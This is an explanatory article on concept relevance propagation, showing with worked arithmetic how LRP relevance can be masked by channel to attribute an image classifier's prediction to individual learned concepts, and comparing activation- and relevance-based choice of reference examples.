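# Concept relevance propagation and concept-conditional attribution

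## What does an ordinary attribution map leave out?

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) explains individual predictions of a neural network. Given a photograph and the label "dog", for example, it calculates how much of the score for "dog" passed through a chosen part of the network, perhaps one that responds to fur, and which pixels that share came from. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues introduced CRP in a 2022 preprint, *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023. CRP extends an older technique, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which produces an attribution map, or heatmap, that gives each pixel a number for its share of responsibility for the prediction. The argument for CRP is that such a map loses information, which is easiest to see in the arithmetic of LRP.

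### The parts of an image classifier

An image classifier turns a grid of pixel values into a score for each class. It does this in layers of simple units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products (usually together with a constant, the bias), and puts this sum, called the pre-activation, through a fixed non-linear function. The most common such function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the unit's activation, which serves as an input to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the scores are right on labelled examples, and nobody decides in advance what a unit in the middle of the network should respond to.

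Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. In a convolutional layer, each unit takes its inputs from a small patch of the layer below, and the layer applies each filter, a small set of weights, at every position. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel, so a layer that applies *n* filters at *h* × *w* positions produces *n* channels, each an *h* × *w* grid of activations. VGG-16, which is often used in work on CRP, has several blocks of convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below.

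A filter applies the same weights at every position, so it measures the same thing everywhere. Achtibat and colleagues therefore treat each channel as the detector of one feature, such as fur or an eye. They acknowledge that this is a simplification and that a concept may well occupy a set of filters, but it gives the method a definite unit to analyze.

### Local and global explanations

Explanations of neural networks are roughly of two kinds. A local explanation identifies which parts of a single input supported the output, such as the parts of a photograph that supported its label. A global explanation describes what the model has learned in general, often using real or synthetic images that make a given unit respond strongly. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) draw much the same distinction in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. They use "explanation" for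 the collection of features that contributed to a decision on a given example, and "interpretation" for the translation of something abstract in the network, such as a class, into a form people can understand.

Local and global methods each leave a gap when used alone. Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates age from photographs of faces. It places one face in the group from 3 to 7 years, another in the group from 25 to 32, and a third at 60 or over, and in all three cases the attribution map, which is a local method, marks the region around the eyes. The map is the same whether the model picked up the size of the irises, the amount of white around them or the wrinkles on the eyelids. A global method may find a channel that responds to wrinkles, but it doesn't show whether that channel mattered for a particular face. A person checking one decision usually needs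 to know both which part of the image mattered and what the model detected there.

### How LRP divides a score

For a linear model, attribution is trivial. The score is a sum of weights times input values, so each input contributes its own product. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* presents layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as the generalisation of this observation to non-linear models. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They take the score of one class, treat it as the relevance of that output unit, and pass it back through the network one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels.

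Let *i* stand for a unit in some layer and *j* for a unit in the layer above. On the forward pass, unit *i* has activation $a_i$ and contributes

$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$$

to unit *j*, whose pre-activation (leaving biases aside for the moment) is the sum of all such contributions, $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$. On the backward pass, suppose that unit *j* already has relevance $R_j$. It sends each of its inputs a message in proportion to what that input contributed:

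$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

A unit usually feeds several units above it, so it gets several messages. Its relevance is their sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

ReLU needs no rule, because each ReLU output has exactly one input and the relevance passes through unchanged. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in a neighbourhood, do need a rule. Bach and colleagues assign all the relevance to the input with the largest activation, while Montavon and colleagues recommend dividing it in proportion to the activations in the pool.

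A network small enough to work by hand shows the procedure. It has three inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + 3x_3), \quad y = 2h_1 + h_2$$

With inputs (2, 1, 1), the hidden activations are $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 4$, and the output is $y = 2 \times 3 + 4 = 10$. The backward pass starts from that 10. Unit $h_1$ contributed 6 and $h_2$ contributed 4, so the hidden relevance is (6, 4). The pass then divides the 6 at $h_1$ between $x_1$ and $x_2$. They supplied 2 and 1 of the unit's pre-activation of 3, so $x_1$ gets 4 and $x_2$ gets 2. The pass divides the 4 at $h_2$ the same way. There $x_2$ supplied 1 and gets 1, and $x_3$ supplied 3 and gets 3. Adding the shares at each input gives a relevance of (4, 3, 3).

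These numbers sum to 10, as do the hidden ones. This is conservation: the total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next. The proof takes one line. Write out the total for the lower layer, swap the order of summation, and note that the contributions to unit *j* add up to $z_j$:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_i \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j = \sum_j R_j\, \frac{\sum_i z_{ij}}{z_j} = \sum_j R_j$$

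Montavon and colleagues compare the process to current in an electrical circuit, where what flows into each node must flow out. With biases, this holds only approximately. When the pre-activation $z_j$ includes a bias $b_j$, the messages from unit *j* add up to $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$, and the bias absorbs the rest. For example, a bias of 1 would raise the pre-activation of $h_1$ to 4 and keep a quarter of its relevance from reaching the inputs.

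LRP scores and gradients measure different things. The gradient of *y* at this input is (2, 3, 3), and sensitivity analysis squares those values to get (4, 9, 9), which shows how strongly the output would react to small changes. According to Montavon and colleagues, this explains what would make an image more or less a car, when the user wanted to know what makes it a car. Multiplying the gradient by the input instead gives (4, 3, 3), exactly the LRP scores. The match is expected because, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes, the plain LRP rule in a ReLU network closely resembles input times gradient.

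Conservation alone guarantees little. Bach and colleagues show this with a deliberately bad rule that divides the score according to the absolute size of each contribution. Take a linear model with two contributions, 5 and −3, which give a score of 2. The bad rule assigns 1.25 and 0.75. The total is right, but both inputs appear to support the prediction, even though the second lowered the score. The LRP rule assigns 5 and −3. Relevance is informative because the message formula distributes it in proportion to the signed contributions, and conservation is better thought of as a check on the total. How well the resulting scores match what a network computes is a disputed empirical question.

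### Small denominators and the choice of rule

The division by $z_j$ can produce very large relevance values when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit has contributions of 5 and −4.9, so its pre-activation is 0.1, and it receives a relevance of 1 from the layer above. The plain rule assigns 50 to one input and −49 to the other. Relevance is conserved, since 50 minus 49 is 1, but the attribution map contains two large, opposite values because the denominator is close to zero. Bach and colleagues point out that the rule sets no limit on how large such values can get.

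Their remedy, the epsilon rule, adds a small constant to the denominator and pushes it away from zero:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The sign of the constant matters because adding a positive constant to a slightly negative sum would bring it closer to zero. With ε = 0.1, the two messages shrink to 25 and −24.5, which add up to 0.5, so the constant has absorbed half the relevance. A larger ε noticeably reduces relevance even where nothing cancels. With ε = 1 in both layers of the small network above, the input relevance falls from (4, 3, 3) to about (2.7, 2.1, 2.2), and the total from 10 to 7.

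The gamma rule instead favours positive contributions. It replaces each weight $w_{ij}$ in both the numerator and the denominator with $w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^{+}$, where $w_{ij}^{+}$ equals the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the cancelling example, if the activations are non-negative, γ = 1 doubles the contribution of 5 to 10 and leaves the −4.9 unchanged. The denominator becomes 5.1 and the messages are about 1.96 and −0.96, which still add up to 1. As γ grows, the negative message shrinks towards zero, and *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) shows that in the limit only positive contributions receive relevance. The small network has no negative weights, so the gamma rule would not change its scores.

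A composite assigns different LRP rules to different layers of a network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to classifiers of tissue images, uses the epsilon rule for the final fully connected layer. For the convolutional layers below, it uses a rule that is related to the gamma rule and weights positive and negative contributions separately. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that composites give maps that are more faithful to the model's behaviour than any single rule.

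Published advice differs on which LRP rule to use in which layers. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) recommends the gamma rule for convolutions in the lower layers, close to the pixels, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* assigns it to the upper layers of deep classifiers. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) criticizes the need to tune these settings, or mix the rules, for each dataset. An LRP map therefore reflects a few human choices as well as the network, and so does a CRP map, because CRP works with the same composites.

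### What the sum hides

None of these refinements restores the information that CRP is meant to recover, which is lost when a unit adds up its messages. Here is the small network again, using the plain rule, with each input's relevance listed separately for each hidden unit it came through.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through h1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Through h2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
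| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

The attribution map contains only the bottom row, where the inputs $x_2$ and $x_3$ each have a score of 3. All of the score on $x_3$ came through $h_2$, whereas $x_2$ received 2 through $h_1$ and 1 through $h_2$. If $h_1$ detected colour and $h_2$ detected shape, the map would show that $x_2$ mattered, but not that it mattered mostly for its colour.

Different networks can also produce the same bottom row. Suppose another network has hidden units $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + 3x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_3)$ and adds them to get its output. For the same inputs, its hidden activations are 7 and 3, its output is 10, and LRP again yields (4, 3, 3), but this time all the relevance on $x_2$ comes through one unit. The two networks agree on every input without negative values, but if $x_2$ changes from 1 to −3, the original network outputs 0 and the other outputs 3.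 Two networks can therefore make the same prediction with the same attribution map but compute it differently, and that difference can change their outputs on other inputs.

Mixing can also hide an input's relevance. If $x_2$ had received 2 through one hidden unit and −2 through the other, its score would be zero, the same as that of an input the network ignored.

In a real classifier, such a table has hundreds of rows for a single layer, and the map still shows only their sum. Achtibat and colleagues call this a superposition of attribution maps. In their bird classifiers, the maps almost always mark the head or upper body for all the species they examined. For a photograph that the model labels "Northern Flicker", a kind of woodpecker, the most relevant area is the head, particularly the black eye and a red stripe. The model may be relying on the stripe's colour, but the map would look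 the same if only its shape had counted. The map also doesn't show how much the eye and stripe mattered as features compared with, say, the pattern of the feathers. Viewers have to supply the reason themselves, and they may accept one because it sounds right.

Users of LRP already avoid this kind of mixing at the network's output. They start the backward pass from the score of a single class and set the other outputs to zero. Achtibat and colleagues show that when relevance starts from all ten outputs of a handwritten-digit classifier at once, the ten maps merge, and a positive or negative score on a pixel no longer means support for or evidence against any particular digit. In the layers below the output, standard LRP still propagates relevance through all channels together.

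LRP has to compute the relevance of every hidden unit on its way to the pixels, so the values needed for a finer explanation were always available. Most researchers discarded them as a by-product, though a few used them to improve models or to find features that predict the label for the wrong reasons. The idea of separating the relevance that flows through different units also predates 2022. Achtibat and colleagues credit its first outline to the original paper on deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that derives LRP rules from Taylor expansions of each layer. Montavon and colleagues noted in their 2017 tutorial that a user could keep only the relevance that flows through one neuron or channel, and so recover parts of an explanation "that would otherwise be entangled in the heatmap".

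## How does CRP attribute a prediction to one concept?

To get an LRP map for one class, such as "dog", the user masks all other outputs before the backward pass. CRP also masks hidden layers. Partway through the backward pass, it keeps the relevance of one or more chosen channels, sets the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero, and continues to the pixels. The resulting map contains only the part of the "dog" score that passed through the chosen channels.

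### The mask in the LRP formula

Achtibat and colleagues write the choice of a class with the Kronecker delta, $\delta_{jy}$, which equals 1 when *j* and *y* are the same and 0 when they differ. If $f_j(x)$ is the score of output *j* for the input *x*, and *y* is the class to explain, the backward pass starts at the output layer *L* from

$$R_j^L(x \mid y) = \delta_{jy}\, f_j(x)$$

The bar means "given", as in probability, so $R(x \mid y)$ is the relevance for input *x* given class *y*.

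For hidden layers they introduce a condition set, θ, which lists the outputs and internal channels through which relevance may flow. The part of the list that applies to layer *l* is $\theta_l$. The message that unit *j* in layer *l* sends to unit *i* in the layer below then becomes

$$R_{i \leftarrow j}^{(l-1,\,l)}(x \mid \theta \cup \theta_l) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \sum_{c_l \in \theta_l} \delta_{j c_l}\, R_j^l(x \mid \theta)$$

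Most of this formula is ordinary LRP. The fraction is still the share of unit *j*'s pre-activation that came from unit *i*, and $R_j^l(x \mid \theta)$ is the relevance that unit *j* received under any conditions in the layers above. CRP adds the sum of deltas, which compares *j* with each entry $c_l$ on the list for layer *l*. The sum is 1 if *j* is on the list, which leaves the message unchanged, and 0 otherwise, which makes the message zero. By convention, every unit in a layer without conditions passes on its relevance.

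The sum therefore either keeps each relevance value or sets it to zero. In code, this means multiplying a layer's relevance values by a mask of ones and zeros, which adds almost no computation to a backward pass.

A unit in a convolutional layer has a position (*p*, *q*) as well as a channel *j*, and the formula for such layers carries all three indices:

$$R_{i \leftarrow (p,q,j)}^{(l-1,\,l)}(x \mid \theta \cup \theta_l) = \frac{z_{i(p,q,j)}}{z_{(p,q,j)}} \sum_{c_l \in \theta_l} \delta_{j c_l}\, R_{(p,q,j)}^l(x \mid \theta)$$

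The fraction and the relevance depend on position, but the delta depends only on the channel, so the mask keeps or removes a channel at every position. A layer with 512 channels on a 14 × 14 grid has 100,352 units, but its mask needs only 512 entries. Because the user chooses only a channel, if relevance is concentrated in one part of the finished map, that concentration comes from the network and the image.

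In the small network from the previous section, the output of 10 gave the two hidden units a relevance of (6, 4). Conditioning on $h_1$ changes this to (6, 0), and dividing the 6 as before gives an input map of (4, 2, 0). Conditioning on $h_2$ leaves (0, 4) and gives an input map of (0, 1, 3). These two maps add up to the ordinary map of (4, 3, 3), which doesn't separate the two units' contributions.

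CRP applies the mask only during the backward pass. While it calculates the map for $h_1$, the activation of $h_2$ is still 4, the output is still 10, and every denominator keeps its original value. Ablation would instead set $h_2$ to zero and run the network again. In this example the two procedures agree, because removing $h_2$ lowers the output by 4, which equals the relevance of $h_2$. They can disagree when further non-linear layers lie above the channel.

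Restricting attribution to particular channels does not require LRP. *TDHook* (2025), which presents a software framework for interpretability, describes a family of methods that restrict attribution this way. CRP does it for LRP, and conductance does it for integrated gradients, a method that accumulates gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

### Several conditions at once

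A condition set can contain more than one channel. If channels $h_1$ and $h_2$ are in the same layer, keeping both gives the same map as calculating one for each and adding them. This is because the fractions in the formula are fixed once the forward pass is over, so the relevance of a pixel is a weighted sum of the relevance at the channels above it.

Achtibat and colleagues compare a condition on several channels in one layer to a logical OR, because relevance may pass through any of them. The comparison is loose because relevance can be positive or negative, and opposite values on the same pixel cancel. Conditioning on many channels can therefore bring back some of the mixing that CRP is meant to undo.

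Conditions in different layers act like a logical AND, because relevance has to pass every mask on its way down. The map for "dog" and "fur" uses the set {*L*: {dog}, *l*: {fur}}, so relevance starts only from the "dog" output and continues only through the fur channel in layer *l*. If we treat $x_2$ as a channel in a lower layer, the conditions $h_1$ and $x_2$ together leave a relevance of 2, since 2 of the original 10 went through $h_1$ and then $x_2$.

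This AND applies to a single route through the network. In a plain stack of layers, a route passes through one unit per layer, so it can't include two channels of the same layer. If fur and eye are both channels in layer *l*, listing them together gives the sum of their relevance. No condition set isolates the part of the score that depended on fur and an eye occurring together.

"Fur" and "dog" are only convenient names. A condition set consists of index numbers, and a person labels a hidden channel by looking at reference examples, which are images chosen to show what the channel represents.

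### How much a concept contributed

Adding up a concept-conditional map gives one number for the concept's contribution to the prediction:

$$R^l(x \mid \theta) = \sum_i R_i^l(x \mid \theta)$$

For $h_1$ the sum is 4 + 2 + 0 = 6, and for $h_2$ it is 4, so the two units account for 60% and 40% of the output. A negative sum means the channel was, on balance, evidence against the class.

The sum can use the units of any layer in which the mask has taken full effect. The choice of layer changes the score because biases prevent relevance from being exactly conserved. With the bias of 1 from the previous section, $h_1$ would score 8 at its own layer but 6 at the inputs. Scores for different channels are comparable only if they come from the same layer, and even then a channel with large biases beneath it loses more relevance on the way to the pixels.

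Ordinary LRP assigns relevance to every unit, so summing a channel's relevance over all positions gives its score for the whole input. One backward pass gives these scores for every channel in every layer, without masking. A masked pass is needed to find where in the image a channel's relevance came from.

Colour in an attribution map shows relevance per pixel, so a faint, wide area can easily have more total relevance than a small, bright one. In the founding paper's example of a dog, the fur channel has a higher total than the eye channel, but the eye looks more important in the ordinary map for "dog". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the eye channel assigns 0.02 to each of 100 pixels and the fur channel assigns 0.001 to each of 5,000. The eye's total is 2 and the fur's is 5. Maps usually scale their colours to the largest absolute value, so the eye appears in full red while the fur,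 at a twentieth of that value, is almost white. In the real example, a channel for the snout also assigns relevance to the dog's eye, which makes the eye brighter still.

The same sum works for part of an image. For a region $\mathcal{I}$, which is simply a set of pixels,

$$R_{\mathcal{I}}^l(x \mid \theta) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} R_i^l(x \mid \theta)$$

The ranking within a region can differ from the ranking for the whole input. In the small network, $h_1$ has the higher total, but in the region made up of $x_2$ and $x_3$, $h_1$ scores 2 and $h_2$ scores 4.

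Achtibat and colleagues tried this on a photograph of a white stork. In the beak region, the three most relevant channels of one layer all responded to reds and oranges. In the right wing region, the top three responded to textures, such as parallel lines. In another photograph, which a VGG-16 network labelled "tabby cat", the ordinary map showed a little relevance on some flowers at the bottom, but the top-ranked channels for the whole image were unrelated to flowers. Summing relevance over the flower region revealed two other channels, with 6.1% and 5.4% of the relevance there. Reference examples showed flowerpots for one and pasture for the other. The overall ranking alone would not have revealed that the network was using vegetation as slight evidence for a cat.

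*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) arranges such scores in a table with a row per channel and a column per region. A row shows where one channel's evidence lies, as CRP does, and a column shows which channels carry one region's evidence. The paper uses its own propagation method and tests it on 200 photographs of animals. Half the evidence from the head ran through 24 of the 512 channels in a late convolutional layer. The ten leading channels for the head and the ten for the body typically had only three in common. This small overlap gives some support to treating regions separately, at least for heads and bodies.

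### Where a channel responds and where a class uses it

A concept-conditional map can start from two places. The maps so far started from a class output. The backward pass can also start at the channel itself, with its activations in place of relevance:

$$R_{(p,q,j)}^l(x) = \delta_{jc}\, a_{(p,q,j)}$$

Here *c* is the chosen channel and $a_{(p,q,j)}$ is the activation of channel *j* at position (*p*, *q*). The calculation doesn't use a class, so the map shows which pixels activated the channel, whether or not that activation affected any prediction.

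For a single unit, the two starting points give the same pattern and differ only in the starting amount, because the fractions below the unit are the same. Starting from unit $h_1$'s activation of 3 gives (2, 1, 0), half of the (4, 2, 0) that came from the output.

A convolutional channel has many positions, though, and the ratio of relevance to activation can vary between them. Suppose a fur channel has an activation of 3 at a dog on the left of a photograph and 3 at a cat on the right. The backward pass from the "dog" output gives the dog's position a relevance of 6 and the cat's −1. A map computed from the activations marks both animals equally, while one computed from the "dog" output marks the dog strongly and the cat weakly, with the opposite sign.

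Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels of a VGG-16 network that all respond to buttons or keys. On a photograph of a remote control, the activations of the four channels partly coincided. But when the researchers propagated relevance back from the "remote control" output, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, the one for typical keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and the fourth had none. For a photograph of a laptop and the class "laptop", the signs were almost reversed. Someone who looked only at the activations might have merged the four channels as redundant.

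Starting the backward pass from a channel's activations helps show what the channel detects. An older method enlarges the channel's grid of activations to the size of the image, but the result is blurry because one cell of a 14 × 14 grid covers many pixels. This method also fails for fully connected layers, whose units have no grid. The backward pass reaches individual pixels and works for both convolutional and fully connected layers.

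An explanation of a prediction should start at the class output. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) does this for a network that takes genetic sequences as input and has outputs for different cell types. For one filter and one cell type, the method starts at that cell type's output and masks all the other filters in the layer. The resulting map marks the individual bases that contributed to that output through the filter.

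### Breaking a concept into simpler ones

Relevance that passes through a channel continues into the channels of the layer below, and its division among them gives some idea of what the upper channel was made of in this instance. Let *j* be a channel in layer *l*, with positions (*p*, *q*), and let *i* be a channel in layer *l* − 1, with positions (*u*, *v*). Adding up the messages between all pairs of positions gives one number for the pair of channels (the formula omits the labels for layers and conditions):

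$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_{p,q} \sum_{u,v} R_{(u,v,i) \leftarrow (p,q,j)}$$

If the inputs of the small network were channels, $h_1$ would pass 4 of its 6 units of relevance to $x_1$ (67%) and 2 to $x_2$ (33%). Sorting the lower channels by this share puts those that contributed most to channel *j* first and any with a negative contribution last. In a concept composition graph, the top few channels are nodes, and the width of the line between two nodes shows how much relevance passes between them.

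The founding paper's example is a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird, which a VGG-16 network classified correctly. The graph begins at channel 102 of the last convolutional layer, which Achtibat and colleagues named "animal on branch" based on its reference examples. They followed the two strongest contributors in each of the next two layers down. Some of these channels responded to the branch, with labels such as "wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby", and others responded to plumage, with labels such as "colorful feathers" and "colorful threads". In this photograph, channel 102 responded to a horizontal, wood-like structure together with something like feathers.

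A composition graph describes one prediction. Earlier methods drew graphs from a network's weights or typical activations, so those graphs describe a class or model in general and are the same for every photograph. In another photograph, channel 102 might respond to a furry animal on a branch through quite different lower channels, and the graph for that photograph would show the difference. The graph also leaves out every channel below the top two, so it doesn't fully explain even one channel.

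Names based on reference examples can also be too narrow, and the graph sometimes shows what they leave out. For a photograph of a leopard, the same network relied on a channel that the paper calls "animal in dry grassland". The channels below it that contributed most were mostly for vegetation, such as "bushy, strawy", but one responded to spots. The grassland channel was apparently responding to some of the leopard's coat as well as the grass.

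Tracing a concept's contributors down more than one layer takes additional backward passes. A single pass starting from channel 102 gives the relevance of every channel in the two layers below. But a channel two layers down receives relevance through all the channels in between, and the pass gives only the total. To isolate that channel's contribution to "colorful feathers", the user has to run another pass with both channel 102 and the feathers channel as conditions. A graph with two branches at each step therefore needs three passes to reach two layers down, one for the top channel and one for each of its two main contributors. Reaching a third layer would take four more passes.

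### The procedure and its cost

CRP, which originated at the German research institute Fraunhofer HHI, involves preparation that a user does once and a quick calculation for each prediction.

1. Run every image in a reference dataset forwards and backwards through the network, and record which images give each channel the highest activation or relevance.
2. Crop and mask those reference examples so that they show mainly the part that matters to the channel. A user can also postpone this until the examples are needed.
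3. For the prediction to be explained, run the network forwards, choose a class (the predicted one, the true one or any other), and run an ordinary LRP backward pass from its score.
4. Choose a layer, add up the relevance of each channel over its positions, and sort the channels from highest to lowest.
5. For each of the top few channels, run a backward pass conditioned on the class and that channel. These passes can run together as a batch.
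6. To compare regions of the image, calculate maps for the remaining channels of the layer too, and add up each map within each region.

Achtibat and colleagues timed this for a VGG-16 network with batch normalization, using 50,000 images and all 13 convolutional layers, on two graphics cards:

| Stage | GeForce GTX 1080 Ti | Titan RTX |
|---|---|---|
| Finding reference examples | 27 min | 21 min |
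| Cropping and masking them | 50 min | 28 min |
| Ranking channels and mapping the top few | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| Mapping all 512 channels of one layer | 11.6 s | 8 s |

The running time of the first stage grows with the number of images, and that of the second with the number of channels times the number of examples per channel. On the faster card, each of the 512 maps in the last row took about 16 milliseconds. Running time is therefore not much of an obstacle for a network of this size, and a regional analysis may not need every channel.

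The steps rank channels automatically, but the user chooses the layer. In the founding paper, the choice is openly arbitrary, with examples taken from low, middle and high layers for illustration. The choice affects the explanation because each layer divides the same score differently. In the study of animal photographs, half the evidence from the head ran through 24 channels in the late layer and 65 in an earlier one. Conservation doesn't determine which division is better, because all the channels in either layer add up to roughly the same total.

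The user also chooses how many channels to show, and a few channels may account for little of the prediction. In one photograph of a tabby cat, the most relevant channel, which responded to cat-like heads and fur, had 5.8% of the total relevance, so the top five together had at most 29%. Five clear maps may look like a complete explanation even when most of the relevance is in other channels.

### Software

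The standard implementation is zennit-crp, an open-source Python package from the group that introduced CRP. It builds on Zennit, a PyTorch library for LRP described in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021). PyTorch can already run backwards through a network to calculate gradients. Zennit attaches small functions, called hooks, to the layers to change this calculation so that it returns relevance instead. CRP then only has to set the relevance of unwanted channels to zero during the backward pass.

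Zennit also uses composites to choose LRP rules, and it makes some temporary changes to the network. For example, some LRP rules can't directly handle batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs in a separate step, so Zennit merges the rescaling into the weights of a neighbouring layer before it calculates relevance. According to Zennit's *Getting started* guide, the library works only if the model consists entirely of PyTorch modules, including the activation functions, so someone whose model calls ReLU as a plain function has to rewrite that part first.

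With zennit-crp, a user writes a condition set as a layer name, a list of channel numbers and an output number. The package's example selects channel 50 of the layer "features.27" and output 1. The package returns the attribution map, along with the activations and relevance of any layers the user chooses to record. A separate command ranks the channels. By default, each channel counts as one concept, but users can supply another definition.

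The package page lists version 0.6.0, which dates from 2023. According to the page, the project is stable and under active development, but its interfaces may change. The documentation is unfinished, and a tool for drawing composition graphs is still listed as future work. The package was still in use in 2026, when the study of genetic sequences ran zennit-crp 0.6.0 with Zennit 0.4.6, the same versions as the founding paper. For models written in Julia, Julia-XAI's *RelevancePropagation.jl* separately implements LRP and CRP.

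## How are examples chosen to show what a channel means?

Suppose channel 274 in a late layer of VGG-16 has the highest relevance for "dog" in a photograph, and the concept-conditional map marks the animal's back. The user still doesn't know whether the channel detects a colour, a texture or an outline. The usual way to find out is to collect other images that involve the same channel and look for what they have in common. Achtibat and colleagues use this channel as an example, showing 12 image segments for it and calling it "fur".

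Activation maximization (ActMax) uses the images that activate a channel most as reference examples. Relevance maximization (RelMax), which Achtibat and colleagues introduced alongside CRP, selects the images in which the channel has the most relevance for an output. For some channels the two methods select very different images, and a person who saw only one set might give the channel the wrong name.

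### Ranking images by activation

Some versions of ActMax generate an image, usually by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase the channel's activation. This is called feature visualization. Other versions choose images from an existing dataset. Achtibat and colleagues do the latter, noting that user studies had found synthetic images abstract and harder to interpret than real ones.

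Ranking the images in a dataset requires one number per image, but a convolutional channel has an activation at every position. If $a_i(x)$ is the channel's activation at position *i* for the image *x*, the user can either add up the activations or take the largest:

$$T_{\text{sum}}^{\text{act}}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x), \qquad T_{\text{max}}^{\text{act}}(x) = \max_i a_i(x)$$

The user calculates one of these targets for every image, sorts the images from highest to lowest, and keeps the first *k*, often eight. If the values come from before the ReLU, negative values can cancel positive ones in the sum, so the user may want to set the negative values to zero first.

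The sum and the maximum can rank images differently. Suppose a channel has four positions, with activations of 2, 2, 2 and 2 for a photograph of a beach and 0, 0, 0 and 5 for one of a street. The beach has the higher sum (8 against 5), but the street has the higher maximum (5 against 2). The sum generally favours features that cover a large area or occur many times, while the maximum favours a single strong response, which may come from a small part of the picture.

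### Ranking images by relevance

RelMax ranks images in the same way but replaces activation with relevance:

$$T_{\text{sum}}^{\text{rel}}(x) = \sum_i R_i(x \mid \theta), \qquad T_{\text{max}}^{\text{rel}}(x) = \max_i R_i(x \mid \theta)$$

Here θ contains the class whose score the backward pass starts from. ActMax depends only on the part of the network up to the channel, whereas RelMax also depends on how later layers used the channel's activation.

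ActMax and RelMax can pick different examples for the same channel. Suppose the score to explain is the output of a single unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the activations of two channels in the layer below. The input (5, 4) gives a pre-activation of 5 − 8 = −3, so the output is 0 and there is no relevance to distribute. The input (3, 1) gives 3 − 2 = 1, which the plain LRP rule divides into 3 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$. ActMax for $x_1$ picks (5, 4) because 5 is the larger activation. RelMax picks (3, 1) because $x_1$ contributed to the output there but had no effect on it for (5, 4). Achtibat and colleagues use a unit like this to argue that even a channel's strongest activations may be of no use to later layers.

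High relevance doesn't guarantee a high output, however. Consider a further input, (4, 1.9), for which the unit outputs only 0.2:

| Input | Output | Relevance of x1, plain rule | Relevance of x1, epsilon rule (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2.73 |
| (4, 1.9) | 0.2 | 4 | 2.67 |

Under the plain rule, RelMax now ranks (4, 1.9) first, although $x_2$ cancelled nearly everything that $x_1$ contributed. The epsilon rule reduces relevance most when the sum is close to zero, which puts (3, 1) back in first place. The choice of LRP rule can therefore change which examples the user sees, and perhaps what they decide to call the channel. RelMax will also tend to select images with high class scores unless the user normalizes the scores, because relevance is roughly conserved and an image with a score of 20 has about twice as much to distribute as one with a score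 of 10.

Achtibat and colleagues measured the correlation between activation and relevance in an intermediate layer of a ResNet, another type of convolutional network. For one channel, they averaged each unit's activation and relevance over many images and compared these averages across units. The correlation was 0.111, so the positions with the highest average activation were not generally the ones with the highest average relevance. They also compared the activation and relevance of one strongly activating unit across images. This is closer to what ActMax and RelMax do, since both rank images. The correlation was 0.547, which means that activation linearly accounts for about 30% of the variation in relevance. These results cover only one channel and one unit, so they show that the two measures can diverge but not how often they do.

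### Examples that suggest different names

Channel 350 in a late layer of VGG-16 is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. The network learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ActMax selects brightly coloured cars and vegetables with a coarse surface pattern. Eight of the ten classes with the highest average activation are vehicles, such as "ambulance" and "fire truck", and the other two are "banana" and "artichokes". RelMax also finds vehicles, but the three classes with the most relevance are "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile", and the images are mostly grey. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the network uses the pattern detector mainly for reptiles. In their view, the bananas and artichokes resemble a reptile's scales in structure but are too colourful.

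Achtibat and colleagues also compare the top-ranked image from each method. In the top RelMax image, an alligator, channel 350 is the second most relevant channel in its layer, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance (the sum of the relevance values, ignoring their signs). In the top ActMax image, an ambulance, it ranks 27th, with 0.8%. The higher share for the alligator is expected, because RelMax selects images by relevance. The low rank for the ambulance is more informative, because no image in the dataset activated the channel more. Achtibat and colleagues say that the channel made no significant contribution there, which may be slightly too strong, because the average share in a layer of 512 channels is only about 0.2%.

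A better-supported case comes from the first layer of a ResNet34 network that classifies bird species. Channels 38 and 55 could look like duplicates because both have green ActMax examples, but the RelMax examples for channel 55 are yellow. In a photograph with both green and yellow parts, both channels activated strongly on the green. The relevance of channel 38 was also highest on a green patch, but that of channel 55 was highest on a yellow one.

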